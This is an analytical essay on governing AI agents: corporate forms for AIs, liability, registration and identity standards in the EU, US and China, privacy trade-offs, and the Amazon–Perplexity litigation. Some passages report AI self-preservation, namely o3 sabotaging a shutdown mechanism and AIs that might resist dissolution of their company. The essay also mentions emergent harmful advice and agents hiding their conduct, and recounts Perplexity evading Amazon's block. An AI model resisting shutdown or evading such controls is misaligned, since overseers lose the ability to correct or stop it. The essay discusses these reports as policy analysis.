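Arbel and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that A-corps would produce thick identity without anyone having to work out what AIs want. Their argument rests on what they call the *resource constraint thesis*. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs money and, above all, computing power. If it can hold these only through an A-corp, it has reason to protect the company's assets. The AI with the main key will then share control only with AIs it trusts to pursue the same goal.

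Suppose the manager wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and another instance of the same model has been told to book one to Copenhagen. The manager can let the second instance find a taxi to the airport without giving it the power to buy tickets. If the manager trusts the wrong AI with the company's money, the two may race to spend it on different trips until it runs out. Over time, the A-corps that survive would be those whose controlling AIs share the same goals. Such a company would behave like a single agent and would take precautions to avoid damages that set back its goals.

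This is an ingenious answer to Kolt's point that AI agents don't care about money. They don't need to if they understand that losing it will make their task harder. But each part of the argument needs more support.

It assumes that agents have goals stable enough for costs to influence what they do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments in which language models made choices much like those of the rational decision-makers in economics textbooks. Other researchers dispute that the models' preferences are stable. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe, a model trained to write insecure code also began recommending that an unhappy spouse hire an assassin. They conclude that nobody can assume an agent built to pursue a goal is really pursuing it. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models change their behaviour as legal penalties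 change. This supports the idea that models respond to incentives described to them, but it is far from showing that a company of AIs would organise itself around those incentives.

An agent with an hour to book a flight also has no reason to care about damages that a court may award two years later. The resource constraint can discipline a manager with long-term goals, but only if that manager supervises the short-lived agents well.

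The economic mechanism also works only if A-corps are the only practical way for agents to get resources. If an agent can run on its owner's computers, use a stolen account or hold cryptocurrency under no name, losing the A-corp's assets hurts it less. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because strangers don't choose the agents that harm them, dishonest agents can lie about their credentials, and some counterparties prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues want the law to eventually require AIs that act in public to be registered, and to require businesses to check the registration. The economic mechanism therefore depends on an effective legal mandate.

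Sharing control carefully is also hard, because the manager would need to know its own goals and judge those of other AIs. Arbel and colleagues cite early evidence that models can report some of their internal states, but admit that this would not show a Claude model what a GPT model's goals are. A manager that had read the Harbour View's page might also hand over a token in a mistaken attempt to serve the company.

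Competition would then have to correct the mistakes. It may well eliminate A-corps whose AIs fight over money, but a coherent company can still be dangerous. In the earlier example, with 20% of harms traced, an A-corp that skipped the precaution would come out $6,000 a year ahead of a careful rival, so competition would favour the careless company. Even at an 80% tracing rate, only 0.8% of careless A-corps would face a successful claim in a given year. The others would look well run, and each claim would come only after somebody had lost $2 million. Human companies face the same pressures, and governments regulate them partly because bankruptcy removes careless companies too slowly.

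The proposal also depends on AIs protecting the assets they need to reach their goals, a tendency that many safety researchers would like to remove. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to favour AIs whose goals centre on the A-corp they belong to, and suggest treating the company's survival as the agent's survival. The company's legal survival is easy to define, so researchers could test whether its AIs try to prevent its closure. But AIs that protect the company's assets to reach their goals have the same reason to resist a court that tries to dissolve it. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. They reply that the need for resources, which others usually treat as a source of danger, can give the law leverage, and both could easily be true.

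The claim about thick identity is best read as a conjecture about how markets of AIs would behave. Researchers could test it by giving groups of agents shared accounts, imposing fines, and seeing whether the agents become more law-abiding or just better at hiding what they do.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

The policy writer Dean Ball made the opposing argument in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, before most of these proposals appeared. He argues that nobody can design a legal framework for AI agents from scratch, because nobody can foresee the situations that will arise. Common law, by contrast, develops as judges decide real cases, and it already has answers about who is liable when a removal man hits a car on his way to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket.

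Ball would treat AI agents as tools and hold users responsible for what their agents do, including crimes committed on the users' behalf. Users would not be responsible when an agent goes wildly beyond the scope of its work, as set by the user's prompt, the system prompt and the user agreement. For example, an engineer who asks for a flight would not be responsible if the agent kidnapped an airline executive's son to get one. Courts, or a new kind of tribunal, would decide the cases in between. Ball points out that judges have already treated bots that trade shares, copy websites and collect news as their users' tools.

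Deven Desai and Mark Riedl reach a similar conclusion in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). In Arbel and colleagues' summary, Desai and Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already limit much of what agents can do wrong, and that humans and the companies that deploy agents should remain responsible. Hadfield and colleagues also doubt that personhood is necessary, since contract, property and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) can already be applied to the people and companies involved.

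Recent cases give this view some support, since none of them required a new kind of legal person. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. California's suit against OpenAI tests how much care a developer must take.

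However, each of them had a known defendant. Ball's rule that users answer for their tools helps only victims who can find the user. Judges can't create a register by deciding cases one at a time, and they are poorly placed to require a bond before anything has gone wrong. Registration and the common law can therefore work together. Kolt's warning about control also points to a problem with Ball's exception for wild behaviour. The less a user restricts or supervises an agent, the easier it may be to say that nobody authorised what it did.

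The strongest reason for caution about A-corps is that they could help owners avoid paying damages. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might offload their liability onto an agent. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. With limited liability, the owner of an A-corp would normally lose only what they had invested in it. If an operator worth $2 million moved its agent into an A-corp holding $50,000, its expected liability at an 80% tracing rate would fall from $16,000 a year to $400.

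Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would remain liable for harmful instructions and for their own negligence. Courts could also *pierce the veil*, making owners pay personally, if the owners had given a company too little money or mixed its funds with their own. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily, and are willing to drop limited liability if experience shows it protects owners too much.

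Veil-piercing is an uncertain remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued Carlton, alleging that he had split his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that thin funding and minimal insurance were not enough to make Carlton personally liable. An operator of AI agents could set up ten companies much more easily than a taxi owner, who has to buy cabs for each one. Registration fees would discourage this a little. Requiring every A-corp to hold assets or insurance in proportion to the harm it could do would discourage it much more, and Hadfield says that agents with legal personhood would need either assets or insurance.

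### Bills in Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Under Article 14, such a company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems.

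Arbel and colleagues support the bill's idea but not its details. In a June post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they note that the bill has no registry of keys and no requirement to disclose the owners. A victim might therefore be unable to tell which company's agents caused the harm, leaving no defendant to hold liable. They think Harari's objection has force against personhood without registration, but that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would make personhood a means of controlling agents.

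That reply covers finding the company but not how much money it has. A fully registered automated company with $50,000 would still have little to lose. In late August, the Argentine bill was still before Congress, according to Hadfield and colleagues. They also report that Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, introduced a proposal in July for a new legal entity called an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Delaware's current law requires directors of ordinary corporations to be natural persons, so an AI can't sit on their boards.

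## What do laws, standards and markets require so far?

As of December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States or China appears to require AI agents in general to have an ID or a registry entry. The EU has binding law on logging and disclosure, but it doesn't cover most agents. China has the most complete identity system, which is voluntary for companies for now. US agencies have published advice, and cloud providers and card networks have begun to set their own rules. Argentina's automated companies and Delaware's "Artificial Intelligence Company" are still proposals.

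### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before agents were widely used. Most of its duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as AI used for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, or as a safety component in products such as lifts. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

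These rules cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the sub-agent that chose the Harbour View, so the Act would not have required the travel start-up to keep the log entry that exposed the hotel's owner.

Even the hiring agent is exempt from the high-risk rules for now, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, moved their deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

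| Duty | Which agents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Agents that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Record events; explain the system's abilities and limits to its users | Agents for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 |
| The same | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2028 |

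The disclosure duty in Article 50 protects people. If the engineer's agent emails a hotel manager to ask about late check-in, the manager should learn that an AI is writing. If the agent fills in the hotel's booking form or bargains with the hotel's own agent, no person is on the other side and the duty doesn't apply. The duty therefore doesn't cover most of the dealings between agents that identity systems are supposed to make safer. Even when it applies, the manager learns only that the sender is an AI, not which agent it is or whose.

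The Act also divides responsibility between *providers* and *deployers*, which can confuse readers of the technical literature. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. The travel start-up is therefore the provider of the engineer's agent, even though it built the agent on another company's model, and the engineer's employer is the deployer. If the engineer books a private holiday, there may be no deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

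A company can also become a provider without building anything. If the engineer's employer has a general office agent rank job applicants, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, including logging. It is less clear who the provider is when an agent starts another company's agent and combines the results, because the Act was written for products that somebody sells as a unit.

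The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to agent registration is an EU database in which providers must list most high-risk systems. Each entry describes a product, so ten thousand running copies of a hiring agent would share one. An investigator could use the entry to find the company behind the product but not the copy that rejected a particular applicant.

### American advice and American law

In the United States, NIST is doing the main work on agent identity. Its cybersecurity centre began a project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Much of the paper consists of questions for industry, such as what information an agent's identity needs to include and how agents differ from other software.

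Drawing on the comments, NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Businesses can do much of this now with OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities inside a company's systems. The post also recommends short-lived tokens and DPoP, an addition to OAuth. DPoP makes an agent prove it has a private key whenever it uses a token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

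NIST expects consumers' agents to be harder to identify. An airline, for example, has no control over a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on agent credentials tied to users' identities, but that work was still at an early stage in August. NIST thinks people will keep giving agents their passwords until the secure method is also easy.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Both posts are advice and create no legal duty. In August, NIST still described its fuller guidance as planned.

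The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project also does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. It could help the engineer's employer keep track of its own agents, but it would be of little help to the Lakeside when a booking agent it has never heard of sends a request.

No federal or state law appears to fill that gap. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids anyone to deceive a person in the state about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without naming themselves. The state's newer SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, but it does not require individual agents to be identified.

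### China's identity codes

China announced its system on 26 June 2026 in GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on "agent interconnection". *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports state television's description of a unified identity framework for all AI agents.

The "card" is a code, an account and a set of credentials. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an explanation from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes how an agent gets one and uses it:

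1. The agent registers with an identity registration service provider, which verifies it.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, allocates an identity code and issues credentials.
3. Before two agents work together, each authenticates the other. What they may then do depends on their credentials and on the result of that check.
4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

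Each code belongs to a single agent. A separate document in the series covers descriptions of what an agent can do, similar to A2A's agent cards. Others cover how agents find one another, interact and call outside tools. The series goes further than most Western proposals because it covers registration, authentication and revocation together.

However, MIIT does not explain how a provider verifies an agent, or whether a code leads to a legal person who would answer for harm. It is also unclear what counts as a single agent when software can copy itself. The committee responsible for the standards wants identifiers for both agent packages, which are roughly equivalent to apps, and agent instances, according to the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). If most codes end up belonging to packages, the system will be closer to a product register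 than to a licence plate for each agent.

The codes are voluntary. In Chinese standards, "GB" alone marks a compulsory national standard, "GB/T" a recommended one and "GB/Z" a guiding technical document. At the June press conference, Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, said that the voluntary form left room for several technical approaches and for trial and error. She added that the regulator would make the identity-code standards compulsory at a suitable time, and would speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them. The *Securities Times* (证券时报) article *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* reported her remarks and said that more than 50 companies were running pilots.

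SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the conversion would come after pilot users had tested the standards and sent in enough feedback. It warns that all agents operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier. That is a reasonable reading of the plan, but the regulator has given no date and could still limit a compulsory rule to certain industries or kinds of agent.

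Other parts of the Chinese government are moving in the same direction. In May, three agencies issued a joint policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first to regulate them as a subject in their own right rather than as one more use of language models. Bengio and colleagues report that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wants a central registration platform where users could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses, its declared abilities and its compliance certificates. These are mostly facts about the product. They would help a hotel decide whether to trust a booking agent, but wouldn't show who had sent it.

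On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents. Its eight commitments include systems for verifying agents and shared infrastructure for connecting them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention is formally voluntary, but a research institute under MIIT led the effort, which gives it the ministry's backing.

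Mills reports that in 2026 CAC penalised apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking the compulsory rules on labelling AI-generated content. If the identity codes also become compulsory, companies have reason to expect inspections.

### Is there a common rule on logs?

Bengio and colleagues argue that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident audit trails that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Their evidence includes Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles on AI and a Chinese safety framework that calls for operators to log system and user activity.

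These documents point in a similar direction, but calling them a baseline overstates what they contain. The OECD principles and the Chinese framework are not laws, and the Singapore Consensus is not binding. Article 12 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not mention tamper evidence, so a company could comply with a log that its own administrators can rewrite.

Its companion report gives more useful advice on who should do what. Developers would build logs that capture the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers would protect the logs from tampering and use them to raise alarms. Users would get a readable list of what the agent did for them, so they could check its work without approving each step. Google adds that the logs themselves need protection because they can contain users' private data.

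When several agents work together, whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates them, would keep their records consistent. This works well inside one company. In Chicago, the travel start-up ran the engineer's main agent and its sub-agent, a different company ran the booking agent, and the Lakeside had its own payment system. Nobody ran an orchestration layer across all three, so nobody would have been responsible for keeping their records consistent.

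### Drafts and discussions

Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no body had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026. The IETF returned to the problem in November at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco, with a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). This was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to gauge whether a subject deserves a working group. Such a session can at most lead to a working group, which would still have to write a standard, so AUDIT left companies with none to follow.

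Participants in a joint session of two existing groups discussed a more basic difficulty. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, OAuth's client identifiers have never distinguished very precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it. That mattered less when the software was an email program. If the engineer's agent starts a sub-agent, the airline may want to know which copy is making the request, what that copy may do, or only that a trustworthy company made it. Flanagan notes that these are separate questions and that no service needs all the answers. For example, an airline can confirm that an agent has authority to buy a ticket without learning who granted that authority.

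The several dozen IETF drafts on agents overstate progress, because anyone can submit a draft and it expires after about six months unless someone renews it. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, was submitted in November 2025 and had expired by May 2026.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is writing standards too. *1st Revised baseline text for X.dpidm-aAI* (2026) is an early draft of terms and design guidelines for managing agents' identities. In August South Korea contributed *1st baseline text for XSTR.id-AA-dis* (2026), on decentralised identity systems for agents. SESEC thinks China is very likely to bring its own protocols to bodies such as the ITU once those protocols have matured in China. Chinese companies would then have working products, possibly before the IETF has agreed on what an agent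 identifier refers to.

### What businesses require of one another

Companies have moved faster than lawmakers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its web requests using HTTP Message Signatures, a finished IETF standard. Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, checks such signatures for the sites it serves. Bengio and colleagues describe identity services for agents from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Google's service ties each agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, and Alibaba's records whenever someone creates, changes or retrieves a credential. Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, made a similar product generally available in April, according to Forkast.

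Card networks have more power than most companies to set terms because merchants depend on them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to be registered and verified before they can pay. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can distinguish them from other bots. These contractual rules cover only purchases made through each network, so they don't apply to a scammer's agent that sends messages or probes websites. But they could be quite effective for the purchases they cover, since losing access to a card network may cost a company more than a fine would.

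None of these signatures necessarily shows which company is behind an agent. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) has a system that could help. It oversees the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies and other organisations, created after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could tell who was trading with whom. A newer version, the verifiable legal entity identifier, is a signed digital credential that can also show that a person holds a certain role in the organisation. The engineer's employer could use it to sign the first grant in a delegation chain, and the Lakeside could then check that the company exists and that someone with authority had signed. The identifier would not help with an agent working for a private individual, and it does not show whether the agent is any good.

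AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, addresses that second question. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. An insurer has more reason to test carefully than TRUSTe did, because it loses money if an agent it wrongly certified causes an accident it covers. The incentive weakens if the policy covers only a small part of the possible harm or if the certifier can pass the losses to another insurer. Like the EU's database, the certificate covers a product, which the customer may then connect to tools that nobody tested.

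### How many agents identify themselves?

Signed requests can be counted, but calculating the share of agents that identify themselves also requires the total number of agents. That total is hard to count because an agent that doesn't sign its requests may look like a person.

The available adoption figures are small. In July, China issued its first identity codes, just over 2,000, to agents in key industries, according to Cai (蔡) in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). There are only hundreds of public agent cards, and most organisations still don't treat each agent as having its own identity. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents by Staufer and colleagues, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. Model deployment cards, which would publicly record what agents do in use, were still a proposal in August.

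Low adoption is unsurprising at this stage, because an ID is worth little until somebody recognises it. Suppose the travel start-up spends €20,000 a year signing its agents' requests, and gains €100 a year from each hotel website that recognises the signatures, because fewer bookings fail there. Signing is profitable only if more than 200 hotels recognise the signatures. Checking signatures costs each hotel €500 a year and saves it €50 for every agent company that signs, so a hotel saves money overall only if more than ten companies sign.

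| Hotels checking | Companies signing | Start-up's yearly gain | Each hotel's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −€18,000 | −€400 |
| 200 | 10 | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| 1,000 | 50 | €80,000 | €2,000 |

In the first row, neither side has a reason to join, although everyone would be better off in the last row. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why the most successful products so far work inside one organisation. A company that issues IDs to its own agents can have its own systems recognise them the same day, so it benefits even if no one else adopts the scheme.

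Across organisations, the most likely early adopters of signing are companies whose agents websites would otherwise block as hostile bots. OpenAI, for example, benefits from signing if Cloudflare then lets its agent through to many sites at once. If Cloudflare also checks signatures for a thousand hotels, the cost to each hotel may fall close to zero, and the hotels no longer have to wait for ten companies to sign.

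Signing first would be a commercial mistake for some companies, because a site that dislikes agents can easily exclude one that identifies itself but will admit one that passes for an ordinary customer. The start-up could therefore lose business by signing, even if every hotel recognised the signature. Fraudsters have even less reason to sign, so voluntary adoption will tend to cover the agents that least need tracing.

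A compulsory rule would solve the coordination problem by moving everyone to the last row at once, which is one attraction of China's plan. But it would solve the problem only where it applies. If the engineer's next trip is to Shanghai, her agent may need a Chinese identity code to book the hotel and a signature that Cloudflare recognises to book the flight. Neither system has to accept the other's proof of who she is, so the start-up would have to pay for both.

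## What does identification cost in privacy, power and openness?

Registering the engineer's agent in two countries would cost the start-up money and give two more organisations information about the engineer. Chan and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers.

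Agent records can also reveal more than a browsing history. Visits to airline websites show only that somebody was looking at flights. Flanagan contrasts this with telling an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and lets the traveller attend a job interview without her employer finding out. That instruction reveals her budget, something about her health, and a job search that could get her fired.

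The airline needs very little of this but may receive more of it anyway. If a delegation token shows a €600 limit, for example, the airline can see how much the traveller is prepared to pay. An airline that would have charged €420 then has a reason to ask for €590.

### Matching records from different services

Suppose the traveller is the engineer, using her own agent. The agent buys a ticket from an airline, orders medicine from a pharmacy and arranges the interview through a recruitment site. If it shows all three the same ID, anyone who obtains their records can link them. A data broker could learn that one person takes a certain drug and is looking for a new job, even without knowing her name. If one service's records include her name, the broker could connect it to the records from the other two.

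Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry of pseudonyms that would show each service a different identifier. This would remove the easiest way to match records across services but leave several others.

| What two services could compare | Does a different pseudonym for each service prevent a match? |
|---|---|
| Agent ID | Yes |
| Agent's public key | Only if the agent also uses a different key for each service |
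| Payment card | No, but single-use card numbers would |
| Name or delivery address | No |
| Time of each request | No |

The pseudonym adds little when the agent buys the ticket, since the airline needs the passenger's legal name. It is more useful when the agent is only comparing fares or reading job advertisements. Flanagan warns that even then, the information agents exchange to establish trust could be used to identify their users. If a firm with five employees signed the agent's authority, the user is hidden among only five people.

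Timing is harder to disguise than it looks. Suppose a million agents use both the airline and the recruitment site, and each site gets 40,000 agent visits a day, spread evenly. About 28 agents visit the airline in any given minute (40,000 ÷ 1,440). If the engineer's agent checks flights and interview times in the same minute, the two sites together can narrow its airline pseudonym down to about 28 candidates. If the same thing happens a week later, the chance that one of the other 27 also appears in the second minute is about

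27 × 28 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0008

so two coincidences are nearly enough to identify her. Real traffic is less even, but the agent would still have to wait a random time between errands to be safe, and people use agents partly because they are fast.

The registry knows the name behind every pseudonym, and it may also learn what the agent does. If the airline and the pharmacy each ask the registry whether the agent's ID is still valid, the registry can see that she dealt with both. It could instead publish a list of revoked IDs for services to download, but then a service with an old list might accept an ID that the registry has already revoked.

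The engineer's deployer already has her whole conversation with the agent, and her bank already has her purchases, but each has records only of its own customers. A registry that covered every deployer's agents would be a bigger target for hackers and more useful to a government than either.

### Limiting who sees the records

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail in the records that somebody can see and the number of records.

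The least detailed and most private option is *aggregated* information, such as the number of agents that booked hotels in Chicago last month. Statisticians can add a little random noise to such totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, a method called differential privacy. *De-identified* records cover individual cases without names, and *identifiable* records include the names. The number of records an investigator can see may also vary. An investigator might have access to every record, only to those that match an approved search, or only to particular records after showing a compelling need.

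Each party should have the least access that lets it do its legitimate job. An investigator checking whether the Harbour View had tricked other agents could start with de-identified records of bookings at that hotel. She would need names only to contact the victims, and an independent adjudicator could decide whether to release those names. Some regulators need names from the start. Chan and colleagues cite the US derivatives regulator, which collects personal information on traders above a certain size to add up their trades across several brokers.

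De-identification works less well for agent records than for most others because people instruct agents in their own words. Removing the engineer's name from "find a flight that fits my condition and gets me to the interview on Thursday" would not hide her from a suspicious colleague. Aggregated records are safer, but they can't show which page misled which agent.

Chan and colleagues also suggest *data trusts*, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. If an independent trust held the records, a deployer could not search them for its own purposes, but it could still watch an agent that runs on its computers.

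### Escrow and zero-knowledge proofs

In *data escrow*, a third party holds sensitive information and releases it only under agreed conditions. For example, the registry could encrypt the engineer's name and split the decryption key among itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that any two of them together could recover the name. A hacker who broke into only the registry could not read it.

Much depends on how hard it is to obtain a release. A court may take weeks to order one, and a thief can move money in minutes. If the key holders approve requests quickly, they may stop reading them carefully. A government that controls two of the three key holders can read whatever it likes. A hotel in Chicago may also struggle to get an order from a court in Lisbon.

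A *zero-knowledge proof* lets somebody show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The engineer's agent could prove that a recognised registry holds its principal's name, and that its spending limit covers a €420 ticket, without disclosing the name or the limit. The airline would then have no reason to ask for €590.

The agent still has to be careful about which questions it answers. If its limit is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024, an airline could find it with ten yes-or-no questions, first asking whether the limit is above €512 and then halving the remaining range each time. The agent should therefore prove only that it can pay a price it has already decided to accept.

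Like a signature, a proof can't correct a false statement in the ID behind it. If nobody can connect the proof to the engineer, a victim can't find her. One way to let a victim find her is to combine the proof with escrow. The agent gives the airline an encrypted copy of its principal's name, proves that the encrypted text matches an entry in the registry, and leaves the key in escrow. Existing cryptography allows this, but the airline, the registry and the agent would all need compatible software.

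### Switching off someone's agent

A regulator that receives complaints about a scam could match the ID to an agent and ask the deployer to shut it down. Chan and colleagues see this as a benefit of identifiers, but warn that governments or deployers could abuse their power to carry out unjustified surveillance. A government could also stop a protest organiser's agent in the same way. If businesses had to reject unregistered agents, revoking one entry could prevent the organiser from using an agent to book a hall, pay a printer or contact members. China's identity codes, though voluntary, already let a provider suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

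The damage would be greater for people who can't easily do without an agent. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, who could lose access to a bank or a pharmacy if they lost their agent.

Defenders can argue that governments already freeze bank accounts and demand records from technology companies, so a registry would add little to what a determined government can do. This argument is fair in countries where courts review such orders, but much weaker where they don't, because a registry would make repression easier. Having several private registries would help only if the government could not order all of them to revoke the same person's registration.

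Deployers and registries can make mistakes as well as abuse their power. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user could ask for human review when a deployer interferes with her agent. She should have the same right when a registry revokes her agent's identifier, and she would also need to know the reason.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Companies can exclude agents too. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025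 and Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours to evade it.

Amazon told Perplexity that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. If Comet had followed the transparency rule, Amazon could have enforced the ban much more easily.

A federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, though the judge found it a close question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers.

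The outcome depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September to reconsider, leaving in place an opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

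The ruling does not give agents a right to enter websites, and McCarthy (2026) emphasises that it is narrow in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and according to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. If it could, a signature that reveals an agent would also show Amazon which customers to sue.

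Amazon has since turned to contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

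In its request for a rehearing, which MLex (2026) quotes, Amazon argues that a site's owner is best placed to protect the site and its customers from agents that go wrong. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

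Along with Mozilla and others, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) notes that Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon. It also cites an estimate that obstacles to comparing air fares cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year.

A shop has good reason to block software that mishandles its customers' passwords, but a dominant shop also has good reason to block software that finds lower prices elsewhere. Defenders of identification argue that it lets a site admit careful agents instead of blocking everything that looks automated. This only works if the site's owner wants to admit them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already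 signs its requests, so blocking it would show that proper identification doesn't guarantee access.

A law could require large platforms to admit agents that meet published security standards. Someone would then have to decide whether a platform that refused an agent had really done so for security. Goldman expects no easy answer, because site operators need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more power than that requires.

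### Testers, whistleblowers and anonymous speech

Some useful investigations depend on a website not knowing who is visiting. EFF describes how ProPublica journalists used software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking of products by price hid the best deals from many customers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send requests to Airbnb hosts, and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than identical guests with distinctively white names. If the software had to identify itself, the people under investigation could behave better towards it.

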